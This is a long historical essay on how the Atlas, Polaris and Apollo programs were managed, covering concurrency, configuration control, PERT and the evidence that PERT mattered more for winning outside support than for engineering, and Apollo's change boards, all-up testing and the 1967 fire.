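Schriever called his approach of overlapping design, production and training "concurrency." Wartime programs had done the same, but he was working in peacetime, on what *The USAF Ballistic Missile Program* (Schriever, 1957) described as the largest military development program the nation had ever undertaken outside war. He had to justify his methods to Congress, and having a name for them helped. Gardner made the case more bluntly, saying, "We have to buy time with money."

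To track the overlapping work, Schriever required weekly and monthly status reports from the contractors and displayed the master schedules in a guarded control room. At a monthly meeting known as Black Saturday, project officers reported their problems, and he and his senior staff assigned each one to someone in the room.

The program moved quickly. Thor, a shorter-range missile from the same organization, reached its first operational squadron in three and a half years. Air & Space Forces Magazine compares this with the traditional eight to ten years. Thor's shorter range may also have made it easier to develop.

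The program's speed first caused trouble with contracts. Ramo-Wooldridge had the power to issue binding technical directives, but its staff often preferred to persuade contractors in meetings. Many design changes therefore left no legal record. When procurement officers negotiated the final contracts, they found that the companies' actual work did not match the documented work and there was no money to cover the difference. Contractors also had to throw out production tooling when designs changed, and the Air Force built and rebuilt missile bases.

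Then the missiles began to fail. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers had calculated that for a missile to have an even chance of working in war, it would need to succeed in 90 percent of flights under ideal test conditions. That meant each subsystem could fail only 2 or 3 percent of the time. (If a missile has five subsystems and each works 98 percent of the time, all five work together 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent, of the time.) Flight tests could not establish such a low failure rate, because showing with 95 percent confidence that a subsystem fails less than 3 percent of the time would take about a hundred flights in a row in which it didn't fail. The engineers relied on ground tests of the components instead, and used flights mainly to see how the subsystems affected one another.

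The first series of Atlas flights, which began in mid-1957, had three successes and five failures, and the next two series did about as well. The first operational version, Atlas D, succeeded 68 percent of the time. Personnel errors caused four of its thirteen failures, random part failures caused five, and engine problems and design flaws caused two each. Most failures at this stage therefore came from how people built and handled the missile, so better procedures had a good chance of helping.

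In April 1960 one of Schriever's deputies, Colonel Ray Soper, estimated the missiles' reliability at 56 percent, while the Air Force was telling Congress that it was near 80 percent. That year an Atlas and a Titan, the backup missile, each exploded during fueling and destroyed its test facility. In October the Strategic Air Command, which was to operate the missiles, complained that in a year of having Atlas there had been "zero probability" of launching one and hitting a target. The command had an interest in criticizing the missiles, because it also wanted more bombers.

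### How configuration control works

Engineers who investigated the failures found that the missile on the launch pad often differed from the drawings because contractors, launch crews or Air Force staff had made hurried fixes without recording them. Anyone who later relied on the drawings had the wrong information about the missile.

The remedy was configuration control. By the early 1960s it worked roughly as follows:

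1. Engineers freeze a baseline, the agreed set of specifications and drawings, and link it to the actual hardware and to the procedures for building, testing and operating it.
2. Anyone who wants to change the baseline submits a written request that describes the change and estimates its cost and the delay it will cause.
3. A board with members from every affected organization reviews the request. If an engineer wants to raise a power supply from 5 volts to 7, for example, everyone whose equipment uses that power has to say what they would need to change.
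4. The board approves or rejects the request and records its decision. If it approves, the responsible people update the drawings, the hardware and the contract.

The procedure had force because it was tied to contracts. The government had to pay for any change the board approved, while a contractor that made a change without approval bore the cost. Managers could also compare each engineering group's estimates with what it later spent.

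The change board came from Boeing, which used one in its aircraft work and assembled and tested a newer missile called Minuteman. The Air Force adopted configuration control on Minuteman in the fall of 1959 and extended it to Atlas the following year. Either Boeing or Samuel Phillips, the colonel who managed Minuteman, added the requirement for cost and schedule estimates. An Air Force board that reported on the failures in November 1960 named weak configuration control as one of the causes, along with poor quality control and too little testing and training.

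Johnson, who worked as an aerospace engineer before he became a historian, thinks the importance of the method can hardly be overstated. Minuteman met its budget and schedule. Atlas, Titan and a rocket derived from Thor later became satellite launchers, and from the mid-1960s they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. NASA adopted the method for Apollo. But Minuteman used solid fuel, which avoided the leaks and pumps that had caused trouble in the earlier missiles, and the older rockets benefited from more testing and years of experience. Configuration control probably deserves a good deal of the credit, though the record does not show how much.

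Systems engineering solved the Air Force's problem of coordinating many organizations that were changing parts of one missile at the same time. Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Bellis told a management conference in 1962 that such concurrent work needed more formality, not less. Johnson writes that many of the procedures Schriever had escaped in 1955 were meant to keep technical, financial, legal and operational staff informed about one another's work. Schriever's organization had to rebuild some of them.

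### The economists' objection and the backup missile

While the Air Force was learning to control changes to a design, economists at RAND questioned whether it should settle on designs so early. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, traces their doubts to two ideas then popular in defense planning. The first was that analysts could pick the best future weapon by calculation, and the second was that engineers could specify a weapon so completely during design that the Air Force could buy the production equipment at the same time.

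In *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions* (1958), Klein and Meckling argued that a developer should begin with a course consistent with many possible products and narrow the choice as it learns more, rather than begin by choosing among finished products. Nelson built on this argument in his model of parallel projects, published the next year.

The evidence came from about fifty case studies, mostly of military projects. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, described six fighter planes, each designed around a particular engine. Four of the six ended up with a different engine, five needed extensive changes to the airframe, and only one kept both its planned technology and its planned role. Among 24 weapon projects begun since the war, only three used the engine first chosen for them. Klein conceded he would have liked more evidence. Still, a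 detailed early specification would have been wrong for most of these projects, and any tooling bought to match it might have been wasted.

Klein's advice, like Nelson's, works only if early work reduces the uncertainty. If a developer has to spend the full $100 million on a device to learn anything useful about it, he may as well pick the device that looks cheaper. Klein thought military developers could usually learn sooner and for less money than that. With missiles, engineers could learn a lot from ground tests and trade studies, but they could only see how the subsystems behaved together in flight, when the production line already existed.

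Schriever and the economists disagreed less than it might seem. In a 1958 article for *Fortune*, which Hounshell quotes, Klein complained that military research had too many decision makers and too many obstacles to new ideas. The Gillette Procedures had removed many of both. Schriever also did not treat the first Atlas design as final, as the nose cone study shows. Klein's criticism does apply to concurrency. The discarded tooling and rebuilt bases are the kind of waste he would have predicted.

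In the fall of 1954, Schriever's group could not predict which parts of the Atlas design would work, so he recommended developing a two-stage missile as a backup. The Air Force gave Martin the contract for this missile, Titan, in October 1955. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program* records that between late 1954 and mid-1955 the program also brought in alternate contractors for airframes, propulsion, guidance and nose cones. The alternates provided insurance and kept pressure on the original contractors.

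Titan is only a partial answer to the economists. It protected the program in case something specific to Atlas proved unworkable. But both missiles used liquid fuel, and the same office managed both with the same systems engineer and the same overlapping schedule. The two explosions of 1960 both happened during propellant loading. Titan was about 66 percent reliable, which was better than Atlas but still poor. The Air Force also carried both missiles through to full development, as Groves had done with his factories. Klein and Meckling would have wanted it to try more options cheaply and drop some. Atlas did eventually work, so Titan was never tested as a backup.

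Minuteman, the missile that replaced both of them, was not in the original plan. Colonel Edward Hall, one of the few Air Force officers with experience in rocket propulsion, had joined Schriever's organization only on condition that Ramo-Wooldridge would have no authority over him or his contractors. He had been studying solid fuels for some time. In late 1957 he barged into the office of Schriever's technical director and demanded a hearing. Schriever then took him to Air Force headquarters, where they won approval for the missile.

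## Polaris: what the Special Projects Office did and what PERT did not do

Schriever's organization came to solid fuel late, but the Navy needed it almost from the start because it wanted to fire a missile from a submerged submarine. Jupiter, the Army missile the Navy first agreed to adapt, used liquid oxygen, which boils away in storage and needs complicated plumbing. Rear Admiral William Raborn wanted a missile that was always ready, "like a cartridge in a gun".

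The first solid-fuel design, Jupiter-S, weighed about 160,000 pounds, and a large submarine could have carried only four. Several developments then made a smaller missile possible. In January 1956 a Virginia company, Atlantic Research, showed that adding a lot of powdered aluminum to solid fuel produced much more thrust per pound. That summer the physicist Edward Teller asked at a Navy-sponsored conference why the Navy was designing a 1965 weapon with 1958 technology, and predicted that much lighter warheads would soon be available. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was working on lighter guidance equipment. The resulting missile, Polaris, weighed 28,800 pounds, and a submarine could carry sixteen. The secretary of defense approved the switch to Polaris on 8 December 1956.

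Raborn's staff had already commissioned studies of solid fuel, so they could use this news quickly. But most of it came from others, and Teller spoke at a meeting called to discuss Soviet submarines. Some of the success later credited to management was due to good timing.

Two hard problems remained. Lighting a rocket motor inside a submarine was too dangerous, so gas pressure had to push the missile out of its tube before the motor ignited. The crew also had to know exactly where the submarine was after weeks underwater, because an error in its position would become an error at the target.

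### An office outside the bureaus

The secretary of the Navy created the Special Projects Office on 17 November 1955 instead of choosing between the Bureau of Aeronautics and the Bureau of Ordnance, which had been fighting over who should develop the missile. Watson, in *The Strategic Missile Submarine Force and APL's Role in Its Development*, calls this perhaps the most important decision in the program. Raborn's background as an aviator who had served in the Bureau of Ordnance helped keep both sides cooperating.

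The office started with permission to employ 45 officers and 45 civilians. It relied on the bureaus for technical support, and the Navy planned to disband it when development was over. (Its successor still runs the Navy's submarine missiles.)

Polaris had no prime contractor. According to *SLBM*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the Special Projects Office had separate branches for the launcher, the missile, navigation and the other main subsystems, so the boundaries between branches matched the interfaces in the weapon. A chief engineer had final authority over how the subsystems fitted together. The Air Force had hired Ramo-Wooldridge for this work, while the Navy kept it inside the program office, with some help from a contractor. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which published Watson's article, planned the tests and evaluated the results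 independently.

This arrangement meets the definitions of central authority and systems engineering fairly well. The one significant gap was that Admiral Hyman Rickover's nuclear submarine organization, not Raborn's office, managed submarine construction.

Polaris also had money. On 19 December 1956 the secretary of the Navy confirmed that it had the service's highest priority, and it took about a tenth of the Navy's annual budget. In 1957 and 1958 the Navy cancelled a jet seaplane and two other missiles, partly to pay for it.

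### How early was it?

In early 1957 the office planned two missiles. The interim one would have a range of 1,200 nautical miles, and a submarine would fire it from the surface. The later one would have a range of 1,500 nautical miles, and a submarine could also fire it while submerged. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the Navy proposed a faster schedule, and the secretary of defense approved it on 9 December. Watson's second account, *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department*, gives slightly different dates for the new schedule than the first does.

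| | First plan | Plan after Sputnik | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200-mile missile in service | January 1963 | June 1961 or early 1962 | November 1960 |
| 1,500-mile missile in service | January 1965 | April 1962 or mid-1963 | 1962 |

The submarine *George Washington* made the first two submerged launches on 20 July 1960 and left on patrol on 15 November with sixteen missiles. The common claim that this was five years early is true of submerged launching, which the first plan did not expect until 1965, but the submarine carried an interim missile. The 1,500-mile version was two to three years early, which is still impressive for a new kind of weapon.

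The program saved time in several documented ways. The Navy had no time to design a new submarine, so shipyards cut attack submarines already under construction in half and inserted a section about 130 feet long for the missile tubes. The office put the shorter-range missile into service first and equipped it to launch underwater. When outside reviewers warned in July 1957 that the fuel for the longer-range missile might fail late in testing, the office paid for a competing family of fuels. It later adopted a second stage from that backup work and kept the proven fuel and steering in the first stage to avoid changing too much at once.

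Development still had setbacks. The first test vehicle failed in September 1958, and five more failed before a fully successful flight in April 1959.

### How PERT works

PERT, the method that made Polaris famous among managers, came after many of these decisions. In mid-1956 Raborn toured large companies, including Chrysler and DuPont, to learn how they managed projects, and concluded that they had "nothing of value" to offer. His planning staff then developed their own method with Lockheed, which was building the missile, and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The contract began on 27 January 1958. By then the office had chosen the missile, set its main dimensions, appointed its technical director and won approval for the faster schedule.

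The engineering dissertation *Superpath* (Smith, 2008) reconstructs the method from an article that four of its inventors published in 1959. It works as follows:

1. Planners draw a network of events, such as "motor test complete", joined by arrows for the tasks that lead from one event to the next. An event must be something people can clearly recognize when it happens.
2. An engineer who knows the work gives three durations for each task: optimistic (*a*), most likely (*m*) and pessimistic (*b*). The inventors hoped that asking for three numbers would stop engineers from simply repeating the official schedule.
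3. A formula turns these into an expected duration, (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, and a standard deviation, (*b* − *a*)/6, which measures the uncertainty.
4. Working forward from today, a computer adds up expected durations to find the earliest expected date of each event. Where several paths meet, it takes the latest arrival.
5. Working backward from the final event, it finds the latest date each event can happen without delaying the end. The difference between the two dates is the event's slack. An event expected in week 61 that could wait until week 63 has two weeks of slack.
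6. The chain of events with no slack is the critical path, where any delay postpones the whole program.

Suppose an engineer estimates that a task will take 4 weeks at best, 6 weeks most likely and 14 weeks at worst. Its expected duration is (4 + 24 + 14)/6 = 7 weeks, a week longer than the most likely figure because the task could run 8 weeks late but only 2 weeks early. The standard deviation is (14 − 4)/6, or about 1.7 weeks.

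Four such tasks in a row should take 28 weeks. If they are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, which gives the chain a standard deviation of about 3.3 weeks. If the total follows a bell curve, the chance of finishing is 50 percent by week 28 and about 73 percent by week 30.

The trouble starts when paths meet. Suppose that two independent chains like this one must both finish before an event can happen. Each has an even chance of being done by week 28, so both are done by then only one time in four (0.5 × 0.5). PERT uses the figures for the longest path alone and still reports an even chance. The error grows with the number of paths:

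| Equal, independent paths | Chance that all finish by week 28 | Expected finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | week 28 |
| 2 | 25% | week 29.9 |
| 4 | 6% | week 31.4 |
| 10 | 0.1% | week 33.1 |

A project can therefore finish late even when every estimate in its network is honest and correct on average. Real paths are rarely equal in length and often share tasks, so the bias is usually smaller, but it is nearly always optimistic. The inventors knew they were simplifying. They thought a full calculation would cost too much for a plan of some 10,000 events, and that the estimates were too rough to justify one. Critics objected as early as 1962. More recently, *PERT Completion Times Revisited* used simulations of textbook examples to raise serious doubts about whether the method's estimates of project length are useful at all.

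PERT also left out cost and technical performance. Its inventors wanted to combine them with time in one measure but found no workable way. A PERT chart of Polaris could show that a missile would be ready months sooner, but not whether that was worth giving up 300 miles of range.

### Who used it?

The political scientist Sapolsky (1972) asked people who had worked on the program who had used the original system's data, and Laufer and Russell (2014) quote his account from *The Polaris System Development*. None of the contractors' executives had used it, and many thought that the Navy's technical officers did. The technical officers said it must have been the program evaluators. Staff in the planning division pointed to the Navy's representatives at the factories, who thought it was somebody else.

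Interviews held years later can be unreliable, and engineers may enjoy saying that they never needed the charts. But the planning division had created PERT and had good reason to claim that it was useful, so it is hard to explain why the division would deny this unless most of the data went unread.

Other witnesses support this account. Captain Levering Smith, the technical director, who usually gets the most credit for Polaris, said that people exaggerated PERT's role. Robert Hamilton, who worked for an organization that advised the Air Force, toured the Polaris office to see whether the method was worth copying. He recalls in *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management* (Enright, Hamilton and Lehrer, 1990) being told there that the managers already knew their schedules and problems, and that PERT was exceptionally valuable for presenting the program to Congress.

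Sapolsky concluded that PERT played no direct part in the technical success of Polaris. He found that the office had cultivated its reputation, and that technical managers stopped resisting the system once they realized Raborn cared more about its appearance than its substance. In his view, it did not matter whether the parts of the management system worked or even existed, so long as certain people believed in them for a time. While that belief lasted, the office won its fights for money and priority and kept auditors and budget officials from interfering.

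PERT probably helped Polaris by giving Raborn a way to persuade potential reviewers that they had no need to look closely, which is not how its admirers thought it helped. This gave him some of his freedom from outside review, and engineers can work faster when they do not have to defend every decision to outsiders. Schriever got similar freedom through the Gillette Procedures, which changed who could review his program.

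### Four ways to protect a program

Sapolsky treats this as one of four strategies the program's supporters used to get what they needed. *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List* (Pryce, 2011) gives Sapolsky's definitions.

Differentiation means showing that a program offers something its competitors cannot, so that its claim on resources is hard to challenge. Polaris had a strong case because an enemy could not easily find and destroy a submerged submarine. Co-optation means bringing potential opponents or other outsiders into the organization's decisions so that they no longer threaten it. Moderation means giving up short-term gains to build lasting support. The small staff and the reliance on the existing bureaus look like examples of moderation, since a larger office would have made more enemies.

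The remaining strategy, managerial innovation, is to introduce techniques that make an organization appear uniquely competent and so win it more independence. PERT is one example. The office's management center, where dozens of people met each week among displays that rated each part of the program from "good shape" to "critical weakness", may be another.

According to Pryce, Sapolsky gives more credit for the success to a widely perceived need for the weapon, a competent office and a technical strategy that stayed fairly close to what engineers could already do. The last point fits the interim missile, which the office sent to sea first, much better than it fits the program as a whole. The program needed new fuel, a new way of launching and a new way of navigating, and the outside reviewers of 1957 thought that meeting all of its objectives would require a major improvement in rocketry.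 But they also found that the interim missile was on track.

His evidence is better at ruling out explanations for why Polaris succeeded than at establishing them. Because he studied only a successful program, he could not show that a competent office or a modest technical strategy caused the success. Some later writers instead credit "inspired leadership", which is even harder to test.

### The reputation and its defenders

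PERT became famous before Polaris was in service. In January 1960, six months before the first submerged launch, the Navy's magazine published *SP Plus PERT Gave Polaris Its Spurt* (All Hands, 1960). Peter Morris, a historian of project management whom Laufer and Russell quote, found that PERT received almost as much press coverage as the launch. By 1964 there were nearly a thousand books and articles about PERT.

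By 1962 the Defense Department and NASA required PERT in their research and development contracts. The Defense Department then had the Army, Navy and Air Force each try a version that included costs, so that it could compare the versions and choose the best. Hamilton recalls that his organization was still working out how to judge the trials when the department declared the method a great success and ordered its use on all programs above a certain size. A related style of planning later reached cancer research.

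According to the public administration scholar Russell Stout, also quoted by Laufer and Russell, people inferred that PERT was partly responsible for Polaris's success because the program had used it. That inference would be weak even if the program's managers had relied on PERT every day, and the interviews suggest that they did not.

Four decades after Sapolsky's book, Engwall (2012) asked in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution* why project management researchers had generally ignored the book's findings. He thinks their field is too closely tied to its textbooks and administrative techniques. His article reviews Sapolsky's evidence without adding new interviews, so it cannot count as independent confirmation. It does add a more generous account of what planning techniques can do. Even a plan that is a poor forecast can give different groups a common picture to coordinate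 around, earn outsiders' trust, and make an uncertain future feel predictable enough to act on.

PERT's defenders rely mostly on the first of these. Charles Enright, who worked on missiles at the Martin Company, thought one of its great merits was forcing people to think through how tasks depended on one another. Hamilton found it most valuable for planning and less so for control. Booz Allen makes a broader case in *How PERT Transformed Project Management*, pointing out that Polaris had an estimated quarter of a million components and too many contractors to follow by ordinary means. The firm helped invent PERT and has an interest in its reputation, but the problem the firm describes was real.

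These arguments are compatible with Sapolsky's interviews, since an engineer could learn something from drawing the network and never look at the monthly printout. But if that was the main benefit, a program could have gotten most of it from a few weeks of careful planning, without the reporting system the government imposed on its contractors.

A management method may therefore be famous because of a success it did little to cause, or may have served mainly to protect the people doing the work. Anyone thinking of copying one should find out who used its results and what they did differently because of them. Configuration control did affect what people did, since its boards' decisions determined who paid for a change. Sapolsky looked for people who used PERT's results and could not find any.

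### Controlling a design and exploring several

A method like PERT also requires that somebody can list a project's events and put them in order, and that the engineers know the work well enough to estimate how long it will take. The Polaris office could do this by 1958 because it knew what the missile had to do, roughly how large it would be and which subsystems it needed.

Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016), in *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, compare Polaris with the Manhattan Project. They use a theory of design that separates concepts, which nobody can yet call possible or impossible, from established knowledge. They argue that the structure of the available knowledge was quite different in the two projects, though both are usually described as radical innovations, and that they therefore called for different management. Polaris's managers concentrated on controlling the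 design process, while the Manhattan Project's leaders explored several solutions at once because they could not foresee which problems would arise.

The contrast fits most of the record. In 1943 nobody could have drawn a useful PERT chart of the route to enriched uranium, because it would have left out thermal diffusion and shown the plants as rivals, when they ended up working in sequence. The Polaris program had surprises too. Its new fuels burned so hot and left so much residue that they could crack or jam the rings used for steering, so two men at the Applied Physics Laboratory invented a rotating nozzle to solve the problem. But this was a hard problem in only one part of the missile. The office could go on developing the other parts, and the work on a substitute nozzle did not call the whole design into question.

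In alignment research, a detailed PERT network could be useful for routine safety tests, but for more open-ended work it would consist mostly of guesses.

### A practitioner's view

Richard Kershner, one of the nozzle's two inventors, had also been a technical adviser to Levering Smith and led the work on satellite navigation that Polaris submarines used to correct their position. In *The Arcane Art of Research and Development Management* (1981), he grants that PERT is useful insofar as it makes people plan carefully. But he argues that it can only measure progress against the original plan, and that if the plan is bad, PERT helps keep everyone following it.

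He also thought that detailed control slows work down. An engineer who has eight weeks for a job will take at least eight, even if it needs only an afternoon, because finishing early looks suspicious and leaves no budget for his salary. Suppose a task is equally likely to need five weeks or nine. The average is seven, so ten such tasks in a row should take 70 weeks. If everyone who could finish in five weeks takes seven, the average rises to eight and the total to 80, because early finishes no longer make up for late ones.

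Kershner's remedy was to give people broad responsibilities, so that time saved on one task could go to another. He wanted each engineer to have a complete piece of the system, with clearly specified inputs and outputs, and to stay responsible for it from design through testing to use. He recalled a designer on loan from industry who was alarmed to see a machinist making one of his parts. As far as the designer knew, nobody had ever built anything he designed, and he promised to be more careful.

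These are the recollections of a successful manager, and he did not report the shortcuts that went wrong. In one of his favorite examples, a switch on a test vehicle for Terrier, a Navy anti-aircraft missile, was not working because the part meant to press its button did not reach far enough. Remounting the switch would have taken three weeks, so someone spent about 20 seconds putting a drop of solder on the button. That was obviously the right decision for a single test vehicle, but unrecorded fixes of the same kind were part of what made configuration control necessary on Atlas.

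## Apollo: program management, change control and their limits

On Apollo, a fix like Kershner's drop of solder would eventually have needed official approval. The board that controlled changes to the spacecraft even reviewed a small piece of plastic that was to go inside an astronaut's ballpoint pen. NASA had adopted configuration control from the Air Force's missile programs and issued a manual on it in 1964, but some of the people who were supposed to follow the manual did so loosely. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test, and investigators could not establish exactly how their spacecraft had been put together. NASA then enforced the rules much more strictly. Because the goal and many of the people stayed the same, Apollo comes closer than most programs to a before-and-after test of change control.

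### Who managed what

Four men did most of the work that people now call Apollo's management, and their jobs were quite different.

James Webb, NASA's administrator, secured the money and the political support. Seamans, NASA's general manager for most of the 1960s, describes how in *Project Apollo* (2005). In November 1962 President Kennedy asked whether the moon landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb said no, because he wanted the United States to lead in space generally. But in Congress he used the landing to protect NASA's whole budget, telling committees that even a small cut would end the country's chance of landing within the decade. At its peak Apollo took 32 percent of all federal spending on research and development.

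George Mueller ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters from 1963 to 1969, including the two-man Gemini flights as well as Apollo. He had worked on early ballistic missiles at Ramo-Wooldridge, the Air Force's systems engineering contractor. He dealt with the directors of NASA's field centers and the presidents of the main contractors, and every month he told a congressional committee what had gone wrong and what he was doing about it.

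Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who had managed Minuteman, ran the Apollo program office under Mueller. The official chronology, *The Apollo Spacecraft* (Morse and Bays, 1973), records that NASA announced his appointment as deputy director of the program on 31 December 1963 and that he became director soon afterward. This is consistent with NASA's statement when he left in 1969 that he had been program director since 1964.

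From April 1967, George Low managed Apollo's two spacecraft, but he was not responsible for the rocket. North American Aviation built the command and service module, which carried three astronauts to lunar orbit and back, and Grumman built the lunar module, which took two of them down to the surface.

### Headquarters and the centers

Most of NASA's own work on Apollo took place at three field centers. Houston was responsible for the spacecraft and crews, the Marshall center in Huntsville, Alabama, for the rockets, and the Kennedy center in Florida for the launches. The centers' leaders were used to running their own affairs. Many of Houston's leaders had come from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the research agency from which NASA grew, where they knew nearly everyone they worked with. Marshall had grown out of an Army missile team. When the moderator of a 1989 workshop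 whose transcript NASA published asked whether headquarters had let Houston be so open about its failures, Robert Gilruth, who had run the center, replied, "Well, we didn't ask them. We did it."

Mueller arrived in the fall of 1963 wanting to manage Apollo as one system, and recalled that the centers reacted with "downright disbelief". His reorganization that year added a program structure alongside the centers' existing departments. Engineers in a department such as guidance answer to the head of their specialty, while people in a program structure are responsible for the cost, schedule and performance of one product. In December 1963, for example, Houston's engineering directorate assigned a manager to each major spacecraft subsystem. These managers could draw on the directorate for support but answered to the spacecraft program office for the contractor's work.

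Mueller also set up the same five offices at headquarters, at each center and in most of the contractors. They covered systems engineering, testing, reliability, program control (schedules and money) and flight operations. Owen Morris, the chief engineer of the lunar module, said at the workshop that this let him phone the matching office anywhere in the program and find someone with the same responsibility, even if they had never met. He thought communication among tens of thousands of people was his biggest problem, and the uniform structure seems to have worked well for that.

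Above these offices, Mueller created the Apollo Executives Group, where the presidents of companies such as Boeing and Grumman met the heads of the centers. He also converted many contracts to incentive contracts, which tied a company's fee to results. He valued them mainly as a way to communicate, because NASA first had to decide exactly what it wanted, and the bonus got the contractor's attention.

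The centers kept some of their independence. Mueller insisted that they have their own money to develop new technology, and Houston used some of it to work on backup systems. When a subcontractor fell behind, the prime contractor could often switch to whoever had been building the backup. Some of the friction also lasted. Maxime Faget, Houston's head of engineering, was still complaining in 1989 that headquarters had wanted to pay for studies when his engineers wanted to build things.

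Faget, though, described design reviews in which anyone who was unsatisfied could keep objecting, but only the program managers could decide technical disputes. That arrangement meets the strict definition of central authority fairly well.

### A manual and a repository

NASA wrote down what each side of an interface could expect from the other. According to *Moonport*, NASA's history of the Apollo launch facilities, the centers agreed in February 1963 to keep these documents in one place, and over the next several years they put hundreds of them in a repository in Huntsville. A document might cover how the command module, which was Houston's responsibility, had to fit the service tower at the launch pad, which was Kennedy's.

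The configuration management manual that Phillips issued in May 1964 required each center to set up a board to control changes. NASA also required each center's board to record its own decision on every interface document it shared with another center, so neither center could change the interface alone.

NASA's revised *Apollo Configuration Management Manual* (1970) describes the mature system. The program approved a baseline for each major item, and the correct configuration on any later date was that baseline plus every change approved and installed since. Each center recorded when a change was due to go into the hardware and when it went in, so that managers could check whether their decisions had been carried out.

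Proposed changes went through as many as six levels of review, though most stopped at a contractor or a center. A proposal went to the board at headquarters if it would affect the launch date, the requirements of the whole program or the number of vehicles, or if it involved enough money. Under the manual, all the boards were to approve as few changes as possible. They could approve changes that corrected a safety hazard or met an official requirement, and were to seriously consider those that would save a lot of money without harming safety, performance or schedule.

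Before a design went into repeated production, inspectors compared the first unit with its drawings. According to the manual, this inspection was not meant to show that the unit could do its job. Configuration control can establish that a spacecraft matches its documented design, but someone else has to determine whether that design is safe.

Putting the manual into effect also took years. Kennedy Space Center had trouble applying the new rules to work already under way, and announced plans to adopt them only in September 1965. At Kennedy, a proposed interface document went first to a panel of engineers and then to a change board, which asked every affected group at the center what the proposal would cost and when they would need it. By 1968 so many documents were awaiting approval that NASA officials became worried. Boeing investigated and found that the documents contained irrelevant material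 and that the approval process wasted time. The center simplified its procedures and cleared the backlog before the first Apollo astronauts flew that October. The excess procedure had itself become a risk, because parts might not fit together if nobody had approved the interface between them.

### Testing everything at once

Mueller's boldest decision, also made in the fall of 1963, was to order "all-up" testing, in which every stage and the spacecraft would be live from the first flight and as close as possible to the version that would go to the moon. Rocket engineers normally flew a new first stage with dummy stages on top, then added a live second stage, and so on. According to Morse and Bays, the purpose of all-up testing was to take advantage of early successes, so that NASA would need fewer flights before it could trust the rocket with a crew.

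To see where the saving comes from, suppose a rocket has three stages, each with an 80 percent chance of working when it first fires. If a stage fails, engineers fix it, and it has the same chance the next time it fires. Once a stage has worked, it keeps working.

- Testing one new stage at a time takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 flights per stage, or 3.75 flights in all.
- With every stage live, the program needs one fully successful flight plus one more for each failure. The average number of failures is 0.25 per stage, or 0.75 for three stages, so it needs 1.75 flights.

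The stages fire in order, so engineers learn as much about the first stage from an all-up test, which uses live upper stages, as from a flight with dummies. If the first stage works, they also learn something about the second. But a failure destroys more hardware and may be harder to explain. Faget thought all-up testing was a good idea, but said the real danger was a major failure whose cause nobody could work out.

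The first flight of the Saturn V moon rocket, Apollo 4, went almost perfectly in November 1967. The second, Apollo 6, had major failures in the rocket's propulsion and in the adapter that held the spacecraft. The defects had not been apparent on Apollo 4, so that flight's success had not shown that the rocket's stages would keep working.

NASA had planned to put a crew on the Saturn V only after two successful uncrewed flights. After extensive ground tests and changes to the hardware, it put astronauts on the third rocket anyway and sent them around the moon on Apollo 8 in December 1968. Christopher Kraft, the director of flight operations, said at the workshop that this took a lot of nerve, though nobody in the organization opposed the flight by the time it launched. He also said a malfunction like the one on Apollo 13 would have been terrible. The Apollo 13 crew used their lunar module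 as a lifeboat, and Apollo 8 didn't carry one.

All-up testing clearly saved flights. But NASA also saved time by accepting a risk that its original plan would have avoided, and Apollo 8's safe return does not prove that the risk was small. Faget saw the problem with judging such decisions afterward, remarking that "anything that works is bound to be a good idea".

### The warning of 1965

In late 1965 Phillips took a team to North American Aviation to find out why the command and service module and the Saturn V's second stage were late and over budget. The *Phillips Report* (Phillips, 1965) found that important tests and deliveries had slipped by more than a year, and that the estimated cost of ten second stages had more than tripled. Each department defined its own tasks, schedule and budget. The company's program managers directly controlled less than half of the labor on their programs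 and did not control the interfaces between departments. Managers received no effective reports comparing work with plans, because "Plans are changed to reflect performance."

Phillips also found that the company's engineers were not following the configuration procedures it had agreed on with NASA. He considered the systems engineering inadequate and thought fewer people could do the work better. In a separate letter, Mueller told the company's president that he had "absolutely no confidence" in its future commitments. Mueller urged him to make named individuals responsible for each piece of work and give them control of its budget.

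The report described solving the company's internal problems as the company's own right and responsibility, and NASA did not order specific remedies. NASA asked for a response by the end of January 1966 and planned another visit in March. It withheld an incentive contract for the second stage until that work was under control, but recommended going ahead with the one for the spacecraft.

The review shows that the program office could find out what was happening inside a contractor. Thirteen months before the fire, the director of Apollo knew that the company building the command module was neglecting change control. It is much less clear that he could make the company improve. The bad news also seems not to have reached the top of the agency. It came out only after the fire that Webb had apparently been unaware of the report.

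The report did not predict the fire, though. Its main text dealt with delays, costs, organization and poor workmanship, and did not mention the danger of pure oxygen. A stronger response to it might have produced better records and a better-built spacecraft, but the crew could still have been in a cabin full of high-pressure oxygen.

### What the controls missed

On 27 January 1967 a fire broke out in an Apollo spacecraft during a routine test on the launch pad, killing Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee within seconds. In his chapter of *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* (Cortright, 1975), a collection of participants' accounts, Low described what had gone wrong.

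Low first blamed the oxygen. In space the cabin would contain pure oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, about a third of normal air pressure, and most things would burn there much as they do in ordinary air. On the launch pad the pressure was 16 pounds per square inch, at which most nonmetallic materials burn explosively. Low wrote that everyone had missed the problem despite all the checks.

There had been at least one warning about sparks. Morse and Bays record that in November 1962 an electrical spark started a fire in a Navy altitude chamber and injured four officers who were taking part in a NASA experiment on breathing pure oxygen. The chamber simulated high altitude, so conditions differed from those on the launch pad, but somebody could have asked what a spark would do on the pad.

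The cabin also contained far too much flammable material, including Velcro, plastic netting, paper checklists and insulation. Apollo's designers had coated all electrical connections with an insulating compound that kept moisture out very well but burned in oxygen. They added the coating because, on a flight in the earlier Mercury program, moisture had condensed on bare electrical terminals and disabled some of the equipment.

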